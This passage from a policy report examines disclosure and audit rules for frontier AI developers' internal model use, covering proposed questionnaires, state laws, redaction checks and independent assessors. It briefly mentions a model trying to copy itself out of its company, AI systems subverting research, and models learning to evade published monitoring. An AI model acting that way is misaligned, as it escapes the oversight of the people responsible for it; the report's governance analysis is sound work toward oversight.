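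If a question about leadership asks for a judgement, a company can answer it with a statement that nobody could show to be false, such as "Our chief executive regards safety as the first priority." A staff survey is better evidence, but only if the company also discloses the response rate. If 40% of staff respond and 90% of them say they feel able to raise concerns, only 36% of all staff have said so. People who are afraid to speak up may also be the least likely to respond.

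### The Charnock proposal

The most specific published list for internal deployment, by Charnock and colleagues, has 15 questions in four categories. It covers any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the developer, such as AI research, writing training data, testing other models or maintaining core systems. Earlier papers defined internal deployment as use by the developer alone. Charnock and colleagues rejected that definition because a model that customers can buy may also be used to train its successor.

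| Category | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How its internal models relate to its public ones; their scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research; the share of internal inference (the running of trained models) that they account for; how their abilities differ from those of public models |
| Usage | The tasks they do; how long they usually work without human steering; what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how |
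| Safety mitigations | The safeguards in place; how the developer has tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; the rules and reporting channels for employees; which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond; how it reviews and updates its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and at what seniority |

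The governance questions are almost entirely requests for documents, so a developer could answer them from its policies without revealing whether anyone had broken those policies. None covers who approves an internal deployment, whether anybody objected or how many exceptions managers granted. Charnock and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that disclosing recent incidents, such as a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company, would help outsiders judge how often such things happen. But the list covers only the channels for reporting incidents.

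The question about the share of internal inference used by models on privileged tasks also needs tightening. A developer may measure that share in computing operations, hours of chip time or tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. If the models on privileged tasks process 20% of the tokens but need ten times as much computation per token as the other models, their share is 20% in tokens and 71% in operations. The question asks for an average over the month before publication, so a developer could also publish just after a quiet month unless the rule fixed the date.

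Because the full list would be a burden, Charnock and colleagues put four disclosures first:

1. which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
2. how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
3. which safeguards it applies to internal models
4. what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method

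They chose these because they expect large benefits at little cost or risk to the company. They defend the first three largely by arguing that developers already publish similar information or may already have to report it. That makes the list realistic, but it also means the list requires the least disclosure on the subjects companies are most reluctant to discuss. Only the disclosure about monitoring and responses comes from the governance category, and it covers what a company plans to do about an alarm. A better requirement would also cover how many alarms there were and what the company did about them.

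The question about human review is the most useful of the four, because the answer could show that nobody is checking. But its terms need definitions. If experts review 950 routine changes to the training pipeline and nobody reviews 50 changes to the way the model earns rewards, the developer can report that 95% of changes were reviewed. It could also count approvals as reviews when the reviewer approves a change every few seconds.

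Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues leave "significant" for others to define. They do mention a suggestion, from the same work as Maheshwari and colleagues' guide, that a developer should update its report when something invalidates its published argument that the model is safe. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking for the number of internal deployments and how long each had run, but decided these mattered less.

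The proposal acknowledges that a report is difficult to check from outside, and it doesn't estimate what reporting would cost. It says most of the expense will probably come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. It doesn't settle which answers should be public or which department should prepare them, and it says the list will probably need additions. It also acknowledges that companies may treat the list as a ceiling, or may point to a competitor with weaker governance to justify leaving their own unchanged.

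### Earlier and competing lists

Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024, when an American executive order required developers of very large models to report their training activities and safety test results to the federal government. They divided information into development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations, which included governance. Developers would describe their security standards, staff screening, audits and review processes, "including circumstances in which such procedures were not effective or were not adopted".

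That last phrase would have required developers to report events, which makes it more demanding than most of what came later. Kolt and colleagues also wanted developers to disclose near misses and the documents that set up their safety structures. But they did not define an ineffective procedure, so a developer could have answered with one harmless example.

More recent proposals focus on AI that does AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published some of its own evidence and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules.

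Pachocki is also one of the authors of a proposal for what those rules might cover. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that governments consider standard reports to regulators and outside auditors. An intelligence explosion would be a sharp acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems, compressing years of progress into months or less. The reports would help estimate how likely this is, detect its start and judge whether people are still in control. For the last purpose, developers would report:

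- how they decide whether to use a research model more widely inside the company
- where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions
- how people oversee it
- incidents involving internal models

According to Anthropic figures cited in the same paper, AI did 1% of the company's research and development by itself, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in August. If those figures are even roughly right, a description of who reviews what could be out of date within months, which is a good reason to prefer dated records and regular counts.

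Chan and Padarath's earlier paper turns many of these ideas into 14 measures, with notes on how feasible and sensitive each one is. Besides permission lists and staff numbers, the measures include attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing costs as a percentage of research spending. Chan and Padarath acknowledge that the measures have faults. For instance, the spending percentage could rise because AI is replacing researchers, but also because the company started a larger training run or chips became more expensive.

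These lists differ on which models a developer should report on. Charnock and colleagues would cover every model that does privileged tasks. Maheshwari and colleagues think a developer can generally limit its report to its most capable or highest-risk internal model. That saves work, but the developer decides which model is riskiest, and an older model with access to the training pipeline may be able to do more damage than a more capable one without it. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft released for testing in July, is much broader, covering AI-related impacts, risks and opportunities across a whole company and its value chain, in fields from healthcare to retail. A frontier developer could answer a list that broad at length without saying who approved its last model.

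They also differ on what a developer should have to produce. Whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, Maheshwari and colleagues want it to argue that the model is safe to deploy. The argument should cover two threats, AI that misbehaves on its own and insiders who misuse it, and consider the means, motive and opportunity for each. Writing such an argument may expose gaps that a questionnaire would miss. But its conclusion is a judgement, so two checkers could read the same report and disagree about whether the model is safe. Each fact the argument relies on would still need to pass the tests.

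Kolt and colleagues would have developers tell only the government how much computing power a training run uses. Chan and Padarath rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive and recommend confidential reports, perhaps combined into industry totals. Charnock and colleagues would let the public see rounded or summarised figures, though they accept that a visible shift towards internal research could push rivals to speed up.

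The most important disagreement for governance is over how to measure human oversight. Charnock and colleagues ask what share of changes people review. Chan and Padarath would count the faults in AI-written work and record whether the company found them during review, after review or once the work was in use. Suppose two companies each make 1,000 changes and review 900 of them, and the reviewed changes at each company contain 45 serious faults. Reviewers catch 40 of these faults at one company and 10 at the other. Both companies report a 90% review rate, although reviewers missed 5 faults at the first and 35 at the second.

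The fault count is the better measure but, like an incident count, it looks better when a company checks less carefully. The paper suggests tracking randomly selected samples of the work, and a rule could require developers to re-examine such a sample thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* raises a different objection, that the measures Anthropic and OpenAI publish don't address whether staff still understand the work. Reviewers who no longer understand the work they approve would miss the same faults when they re-examined it.

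None of the lists by Kolt, Chan or Charnock and their colleagues directly covers how often leaders overruled the safety staff. Kolt's phrase about procedures that were not effective comes closest. The other lists are mostly meant for measuring models and the people who supervise them, so a drafter could take many questions about internal use from these lists but would have to write the ones about objections and exceptions separately.

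## Deciding who receives each fact, and when

A disclosure rule can require a developer to report a fact to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to an outside assessor who examines the company's records and reports a conclusion. Suppose a developer's safety staff write a memo explaining that a new model's safeguards fail against one kind of attack. Publishing the memo would inform customers, but also attackers. Sending it to a regulator would avoid informing attackers, but the public would depend on an agency that may be short of staff or reluctant to quarrel with a large employer. If only an assessor sees the memo, the company discloses the least, but everyone else has to trust the assessor's conclusion.

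Charnock and colleagues would combine these options, with a short public summary and more detail for regulators or trusted evaluators. But until the risks of disclosure are clearer, they would let each developer decide what to publish, even though developers have the most reason to prefer secrecy.

Kolt and colleagues would choose who receives information based on its subject. Details of training runs would go only to governments, while information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and governance practices would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information. A government recipient would need to keep secrets, understand the material, have the power to act on it and be independent. Few agencies meet all four requirements, so Kolt and colleagues suggest splitting the information among agencies, for instance by sending findings about hacking to a cybersecurity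 agency. New York's new office should at least be funded, because large developers must pay its running costs.

### Attackers, trade secrets and rivals

A published description of how a company monitors its models could help people evade the monitoring, and could help the models evade it too if the description ends up in their training data. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish between methods of training a model to behave well, which generally reveal no specific weakness, and safeguards for catching violations, which might reveal one. The risk of evasion is a good reason to keep a test log confidential, but not to withhold the job title of the person who read the log and approved the release.

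Disclosing a weakness also becomes less dangerous once the company fixes it, so delaying disclosure may protect the public as effectively as permanent secrecy would. Confidential filing also creates a security risk, because an agency holding every developer's list of known weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. Illinois reduces this risk for its audits by letting companies require auditors to read sensitive material on site, without taking copies.

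Competitors could use a company's training method or a breakdown of its computing power, but they could do very little with the news that its leaders overruled two safety objections last quarter. If the company called that news commercially sensitive, it would mostly be protecting its reputation.

Companies can disclose even real trade secrets to a regulator. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that companies must document aviation software throughout its life, and that American and European authorities can audit the records. They argue that this has helped innovation by making liability more predictable. That is hard to prove, but aircraft makers clearly still compete under these rules.

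In Ding's model, a safety warning leads rivals to speed up. That danger should shrink after an AI system is released, because rivals can then test it themselves. They can't test a system that a company uses only internally, so details of its capabilities should generally go to the regulator rather than the public. Publishing industry totals instead would protect companies less than it seems to. If only three developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the combined figure for the other two.

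### Whether staff would stop writing down doubts

Staff may write fewer or vaguer objections if they expect strangers to read them. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. When the committee faced pressure in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that this would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in LSE's *Greater transparency at the Fed*). The committee decided to publish each transcript five years after the meeting.

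*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used text-analysis software to compare meetings before and after the change. In theory, members who expect the public to read their words might prepare more carefully or repeat their colleagues' views to avoid standing out. The study found evidence of both, and its measure of members' influence suggests that the benefit from better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

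*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examined whether members became less willing to disagree. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) counts that paper as support for Greenspan's concern, but reaches the opposite conclusion itself. Transcripts may also miss part of the effect, since members can settle disagreements privately before a meeting.

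AI safety staff would probably react more strongly than the committee did. The committee's members are senior officials who are hard to dismiss, and they knew the transcripts would not be published for five years. A junior researcher has much less protection, and a rule requiring objections to be published within weeks would leave little time for anger to subside.

Aviation encourages people to report problems by protecting those who do. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, may not use these reports to punish the pilot unless the reports involve an accident or a crime. After Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment in 2001, their reports rose from very few a year to hundreds. Denmark also made reporting compulsory,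 so the protection may not explain the whole increase.

American medical law is one example of how to limit the legal protection given to safety disclosures. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to send confidential safety analyses to specialist organisations, and courts generally cannot use those analyses against them. The protection does not cover the patient's original medical record, so a hospital cannot hide a botched operation by discussing it in a safety review.

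A rule for AI developers could work similarly. The objector's name and exact words would stay confidential, at least at first, but the company would still have to disclose that its leaders overruled an objection. Only a ban on retaliation can protect the researcher from an angry manager who already has the memo, but confidentiality would give managers less reason to discourage written objections.

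Keeping everything secret would not guarantee candour. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Managers have one less reason to deal with a warning if nobody outside the company will ever learn that they ignored it.

### Who checks a redaction

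SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But in the text that AGORA reproduces, no one is responsible for checking whether a redaction was necessary.

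Suppose a report reads, "The safety team recommended [trade secret], and leadership approved the release." The redacted words could describe a valuable testing method, or they could be "a three-month delay". The attorney general could presumably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

Developers often would not need to redact an awkward fact, because SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a company can leave the fact out of a summary without saying so. The public does not get even a summary of risk assessments of internal use. Lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

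New York's original bill would have provided a check on redactions by letting the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *Guide to the RAISE Act* lists the state's homeland security division as a second recipient. The amended act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's redaction wording and gives the new office no express right to the full text.

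The office could probably fix this. It may consider new reporting requirements, and one of the act's examples is requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, so the office has a good argument for demanding an unredacted copy.

The Illinois General Assembly's act lets the auditor see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, but the state receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report. If officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact what it shows them. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some. Unless officials obtain them, an auditor paid by the developer will know more about its safety governance than the state does.

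A better rule would require the company to give the regulator an unredacted copy, with the reason for each redaction, on the day it publishes the redacted version. Officials could then check a random sample instead of every redaction. If 20 of a company's 200 redactions are improper, a random sample of 20 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The regulator would also need the power to publish whatever the company should not have removed. Otherwise the company could hide an embarrassing fact during the weeks when it was most newsworthy and face no consequences when the regulator objected.

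### Who reads public reports

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure mostly fails because people do not read it or cannot use what they read. Plenty of evidence supports them. For example, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen found that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement.

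Ben-Shahar and Schneider were mainly concerned with ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions, such as patients and borrowers. Few chatbot users will read the developer's safety framework, so a rule that relied on them to do so would fail. But Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure can work when it fits into decisions people already make, and that journalists, campaign groups and other specialists can interpret it for everyone else. One of their examples of success was Los Angeles' restaurant grade cards, which customers noticed, although the claimed drop in illness has not held up.

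Such specialists already exist for AI developers, including the bloggers who scrutinized Anthropic's charter and share sale documents and the researchers who scored the safety frameworks. But there are few of them, and much of their work is voluntary. A short table of countable facts would help them more than another long framework, because one reader can spot a changed number and tell everyone else.

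Enforcement also depends on these readers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Journalists can check whether a company keeps its commitments only if they can read them.

Insurers might read more closely because they would have to pay for a mistake. Research cited by Kierans and colleagues found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how nuclear operators govern themselves, not just whether they meet the minimum rules. AI developers' insurers could do the same if they cover enough of the potential damage to have a reason to. Rivals will also read the reports, and may copy a good practice or use a competitor's bad one to excuse their own.

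Publicity can also harm the wrong company. A developer that discloses a few overruled objections may get worse headlines than one that discouraged its staff from objecting at all, and some journalists will leave out the total number of objections even if the rule requires developers to disclose it.

Confidential reports may go unread too, and outsiders would be less likely to notice. California and New York require officials to review the incident reports that developers send them, but neither law expressly requires anyone to review the summaries of internal-use risk. New York's office may share those summaries with other government bodies, while California's law expressly allows sharing only of incident reports and employees' reports. If nobody at California's Office of Emergency Services understands a summary, the law doesn't clearly allow the office to send it to an agency that would.

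### Calendar, release or event

Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on 10 January and replaces it on 20 March without releasing it. If reports are due only when a model is released, nobody outside the company hears about it. A quarterly report would arrive in April, after the company had stopped using the model. A report triggered by a significant change could arrive within days, but only if the company decided the change was significant.

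Charnock and colleagues see release-based reports as the most convenient, since developers already publish a document with each new model. But internal models change continually through further training and new uses, so a public release is a poor moment to describe them. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce. The regulator learns more from reports triggered by changes, but these rely on developers to monitor themselves and may encourage rushed work. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose combining a 90-day limit with earlier reports after significant changes.

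If companies report every 90 days, an average of 45 days will pass between an event and the end of the reporting period, plus the time the company takes to write its report. That is slow when a company's use of AI in its own research can change completely within months. But a company that must file every quarter cannot hide an event by staying silent. It would have to write "none", which someone could later show was false.

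A duty to report at regular intervals is weaker if developers can change the interval. California lets developers set their own schedule for reporting on internal use, and New York lets them ask for a longer interval. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises large developers to consider negotiating less frequent summaries. A legislator who wants quarterly reports should set a maximum interval that no agreement can lengthen.

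The trigger for an urgent report should be an act that leaves a dated record, such as giving a new model to staff outside the training team or overruling a written objection. If the trigger were a "significant change", people could dispute whether a change was significant. To reduce paperwork, a company could file a short statement when nothing had changed and a full one after a major change, as in a proposal that Charnock and colleagues describe.

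### A release approved over an objection

On 1 March 2027, a safety researcher objects in writing to a planned release because the model's safeguards against helping hackers failed in 3 of 40 tests. The chief executive approves the release on 8 March, and the company releases the model on 15 March. None of the three state laws expressly requires the company to tell anyone about the objection. A rule that did could set these deadlines:

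| Deadline | Recipient | What the company or assessor must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2027, three days after approval | Regulator | The full objection without the researcher's name, the test results, the chief executive's written reasons and the planned release date |
| 15 March, the day of release | Public | A statement that the chief executive approved the release over one written safety objection |
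| 22 March, two weeks after approval | Assessor | Access to the whole file, including messages and drafts, and to the staff involved |
| 30 April, a month after the quarter ends | Public | The number of objections that managers accepted, staff withdrew and managers overruled, including those about internal models |
| 7 May, 60 days after approval | Regulator | The assessor's full report |
| 6 June, 30 days after that report | Public | The assessor's conclusion, with every redaction marked and a clean copy for the regulator |
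| 15 March 2028, a year after release | Public | The objection and the chief executive's reasons, without the researcher's name or anything an attacker could still use |

The regulator learns of the approval four days before the model's release. It may have no power to stop the release, but it can ask why the chief executive thought three failures were acceptable. If the company wanted to approve and release the model on the same day, it would have to notify the regulator first, so that it couldn't avoid questions by rushing.

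The statement on release day does not mention hacking, because attackers would then know which safeguards to try. So customers learn that there was an objection, but not whether it matters to them. They would have to wait for the assessor, who can check whether the researcher described the tests fairly, whether the chief executive saw the objection before deciding, and whether anyone pressured other staff to withdraw theirs.

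A one-year delay is much shorter than the Federal Reserve's five years, but AI developers replace their models quickly, so most of the memo should be harmless by then. If the weakness still exists, the regulator could allow a longer delay for the dangerous passages. It should announce any extension, since a developer could otherwise keep a memo secret by never fixing the weakness.

If the company used the model only for its own research, there would be no release and so no statement on 15 March. The regulator's and assessor's deadlines would still run from 8 March, because they depend on the approval, and the public would first learn of the objection as part of April's count. The one-year delay before the memo is published would also run from the approval. Otherwise, the company could postpone publication forever by keeping the model in-house.

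## Independent checks on what developers report

An outside assessor with access to a developer's files still has to reach a conclusion that other people can rely on. Suppose a developer reports that in 2027 its staff never used a new model widely before the model's safety review was complete. The assessor can test this claim much as an auditor tests a company's accounts, by comparing it with records that different people made for different purposes.

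### How a check works

The checker first obtains every version of the company's written rule that applied during the year and establishes what its terms mean. "Widely" could mean that more than 50 people outside the training team have used the model, and a review could count as complete once the responsible manager signs the decision. The law or the regulator should set these definitions beforehand, because a company that sets them after the checker arrives can pick ones it already meets.

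The checker needs a list of every model the company ran that year. The system that assigns computing power or controls who can log in to each model is a better source than the safety team's list of completed reviews. Staff can't easily use a model without leaving a trace in that system, while the safety team's list would omit any model that nobody reviewed.

A computer can compare the dates for all 120. The table shows what the checker might find for four of them.

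| Model | Passed 50 outside users | Date on the signed review | Other evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 March | 9 March | Nobody has changed the review file since 9 March | The claim holds |
| B | 3 May | 2 May | The review file dates from 19 May | Wide use probably began 16 days before the review |
| C | 10 June | No review | The company calls it a minor update of model A | Unresolved, because the rule doesn't define a new model |
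| D | Never | 30 September | From August, 12 people ran 10,000 automated agents on it | The claim holds as worded, but the wording misses the riskiest use |

Model B's dates suggest that someone backdated the review, but copying a file can also give it a new creation date. The checker would therefore ask for the original file or the email in which the reviewer sent it.

The checker can't tell from dates whether a manager did more than sign, so they also have to read complete files, which takes much longer. Suppose that in 6 of the 120 files, the manager signed without seeing the test results. A random sample of 30 files has an 83% chance of including at least one of them, and a random sample of 47 has a 95% chance. A checker who reads 47 randomly chosen files and finds none can state with 95% confidence that fewer than six exist. This assumes the checker would recognise such a case, so the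 files need to include messages and drafts.

The checker also interviews staff, choosing whom to see and meeting them without managers or company lawyers. "When did you first use this model?" is a better question than "Did the company follow its policy?", because the checker can compare the answer with the login records. The checker should also ask engineers an open question about models missing from the list, since an engineer may know of a research cluster that the login system doesn't cover. Staff will say more if the checker keeps their names out of the report and the law protects them from retaliation.

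Finally, the checker gives an opinion with limited or reasonable assurance, as for an ESG report. A useful opinion on this developer might read: "We compared dates for all 120 models. Staff probably used one model widely before its review, and we could not determine whether another model needed a review. We read 47 files chosen at random and found no approval without test results. The company did not give us records from one computing cluster." A reader learns far more from this than from "The company complied in all material respects".

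### Auditors whom the developer hires

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's act will similarly require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its section on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, which must cover reviews before a model's extensive internal use, so an auditor could test a claim very like the one above. But if the framework promises only that the safety team "considers" test results, the auditor will have little to test. The audit does not have to cover incident reporting, which falls under a different section.

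The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the findings. The auditor needs technical experts in frontier model safety. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list who worked on the audit, what they examined and any conflicts of interest. As Levi and colleagues explain, the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

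The report has to describe deviations only if they are "material", and it has to conclude whether the developer "substantially complied". One auditor might list model B, while another might decide that 16 days didn't matter and leave it out. A better rule would require the report to list every deviation and let readers judge.

The larger problem is that the developer still chooses the auditor and decides each year whether to rehire it. Even with a ban on paying for good results, an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to please the developer, especially in a market with perhaps five or six clients, where losing one would substantially reduce its income.

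The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

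The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement.

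The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Honest audits led to these cuts, probably because the regulator penalised severe violations once it knew about them.

The researchers changed several things together, so they could not fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the central fee and the repeat measurements. An AI audit also has no equivalent of the instrument an engineer can put in a chimney. But a second checker can repeat a comparison of dates or reread a file, so the method should work for many of the disclosures this report proposes. It would work badly for questions such as whether a review was thorough.

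American research on company audits also supports checking the auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the board could inspect with others that it couldn't because their countries refused access. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and gave more warnings that a client might fail.

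DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors had faulted more of an auditor's work, the auditor later charged more and gave more adverse opinions on clients' controls. Most of the increase in adverse opinions was among clients whose accounts turned out to contain errors, so the auditors were not simply giving every client an adverse opinion to protect themselves.

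Inspections work less well if auditors know what the inspectors will look at. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of the audits that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, planned to inspect. Staff had gone back and altered their work on those audits. With so few AI developers, it would be even harder to keep the choice of audits secret. If there were five audits a year, repeating one of them would leave four auditors unchecked, whereas rereading ten files from each audit would check some of every auditor's work.

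### Registered and licensed verifiers

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have standards for sampling and keeping records, but there is no accepted standard for judging a frontier developer's safety review. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis, quotes industry groups that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". These groups opposed a bill to regulate AI auditors, but they were right about the shortage. The committee thought the shortage helped explain why California had repeatedly dropped audit requirements from its bills, including an early version of SB 53.

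In September 2026 California passed two laws that start by regulating the auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must join a public register from January 2029 before they can audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company on the matters under audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

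The most valuable part of AB 1405 is a duty to state what the auditor could not check, including any material gaps in evidence or access. In the example above, the company could not get a clean report that did not mention the missing computing cluster.

Lawmakers weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. The earlier version of the bill, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), would have barred auditors from accepting such a job for a year after the audit. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as that work ends.

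SB 813 creates a higher tier, the independent verification organisation. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which contains the signed text, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this designation by January 2028. It must also decide how to suspend an organisation that has a conflict of interest or misrepresents its work. The organisation may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee that does not depend on the result, but developers are not required to hire one.

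An early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers a strong reason to get verified. A court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. This would also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier. Lawmakers removed the presumption, which eliminated that danger but also most of the incentive to get verified. An audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

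The public also learns nothing about any particular developer under the two laws. An AB 1405 auditor gives its report to the company that hired it, and a verification organisation's yearly report to the state covers its methods and funding. The state's November 2026 recommendations would make independent verification compulsory. The Governor of California has ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws. That would help, because Illinois's audits are due to start a year before California's register.

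The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would go further. According to the committee's analysis, a national centre would license verifiers, receive their findings and refer problems to the attorney general. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The risk of losing a licence would give verifiers a reason to resist pressure from developers, although developers would still hire them.

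Anthropic proposed its own terms the same month. An evaluator would publish a review of each developer's risk report, saying whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the conclusions. It could publicly criticize the company, including its conduct during the review, as long as it didn't reveal confidential material. Anthropic also suggested pooled or government funding, which is close to the system that worked in Gujarat.

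### Embedded assessors

An auditor who arrives in January sees only the records that survived the year. An embedded assessor has access close to an employee's and can watch decisions as people make them. An assessor working there in August might notice the 10,000 agents running on model D and ask why nobody had reviewed the model.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

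OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A right to redact "confidential information" could cover the fact that a manager overruled a reviewer, because almost everything inside a company is confidential in some sense. The agreed scope of an assessment can also exclude the question the assessor most wants to ask. Assessors should at least mark every redaction and report what fell outside their scope, so that readers don't take an omission as approval.

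Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits what the staff can see, but they lack an examiner's authority. A bank examiner answers to a public body with legal powers, and the bank can't end the arrangement. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to renew their arrangements with outside assessors. Even an assessor that takes no fee may soften a criticism to keep the access it needs for its work.

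Because METR is present at both companies, its staff can tell whether a practice at one is unusual, which neither company's own auditor could do. But if METR overlooks a type of fault, it may overlook it at both. A law could strengthen the arrangement by giving approved assessors a right of access for a fixed term, rotating the individuals involved, and requiring the company to explain publicly any refusal to show them something.

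### An industry body or a state inspector

American brokerage firms belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for its members, examines them and can fine or expel them. Thomas (2026) proposes the same model for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA covers more than 3,000 firms and spends $1.3 billion a year, funded by industry fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

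Under Thomas's plan, Congress would require every frontier developer to join such a body and create an agency to supervise it. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, would serve as the body. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and company staff could join the committees that write audit rules. Small rule changes would take effect immediately unless the agency suspended them. The body could suspend any model that a developer released without the required tests.

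The plan's main attraction is expertise, because most of the people who know how a developer could disguise an internal launch as a "pilot" work for developers. Fees from all members would also pay for the checks, so no company would be an auditor's sole client, and the body could assign auditors at random.

But FINRA is harder to capture than an AI body would be, because it has 3,000 members and doesn't depend much on any one of them. An AI body with a dozen members would need money and cooperation from each. Thomas replies that a supervising agency could watch a dozen companies more closely. It could if it had enough technical staff, but one reason for the plan is that governments find such staff hard to hire. Members would also refuse to let rivals' employees read their files, so the body would need its own permanent inspectors.

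A purely voluntary body would be weaker still. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared options for AI security by drawing on seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power and chemicals. They rated industry-led certification medium to low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply. They rated government-enforced standards high on both, but also as the heaviest burden on industry. These ratings are the researchers' judgements and concern security rather than governance, but the same reasoning applies, because a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes inconvenient.

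State inspectors can demand records and don't need the developer's goodwill to return next year, but they may still be lenient. State and federal examiners alternate on a fixed schedule at some American banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. It found no sign that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at banks. The gap seemed to come partly from their concern for the local economy and from differences in resources. A state whose budget depends on AI companies should expect similar pressure.

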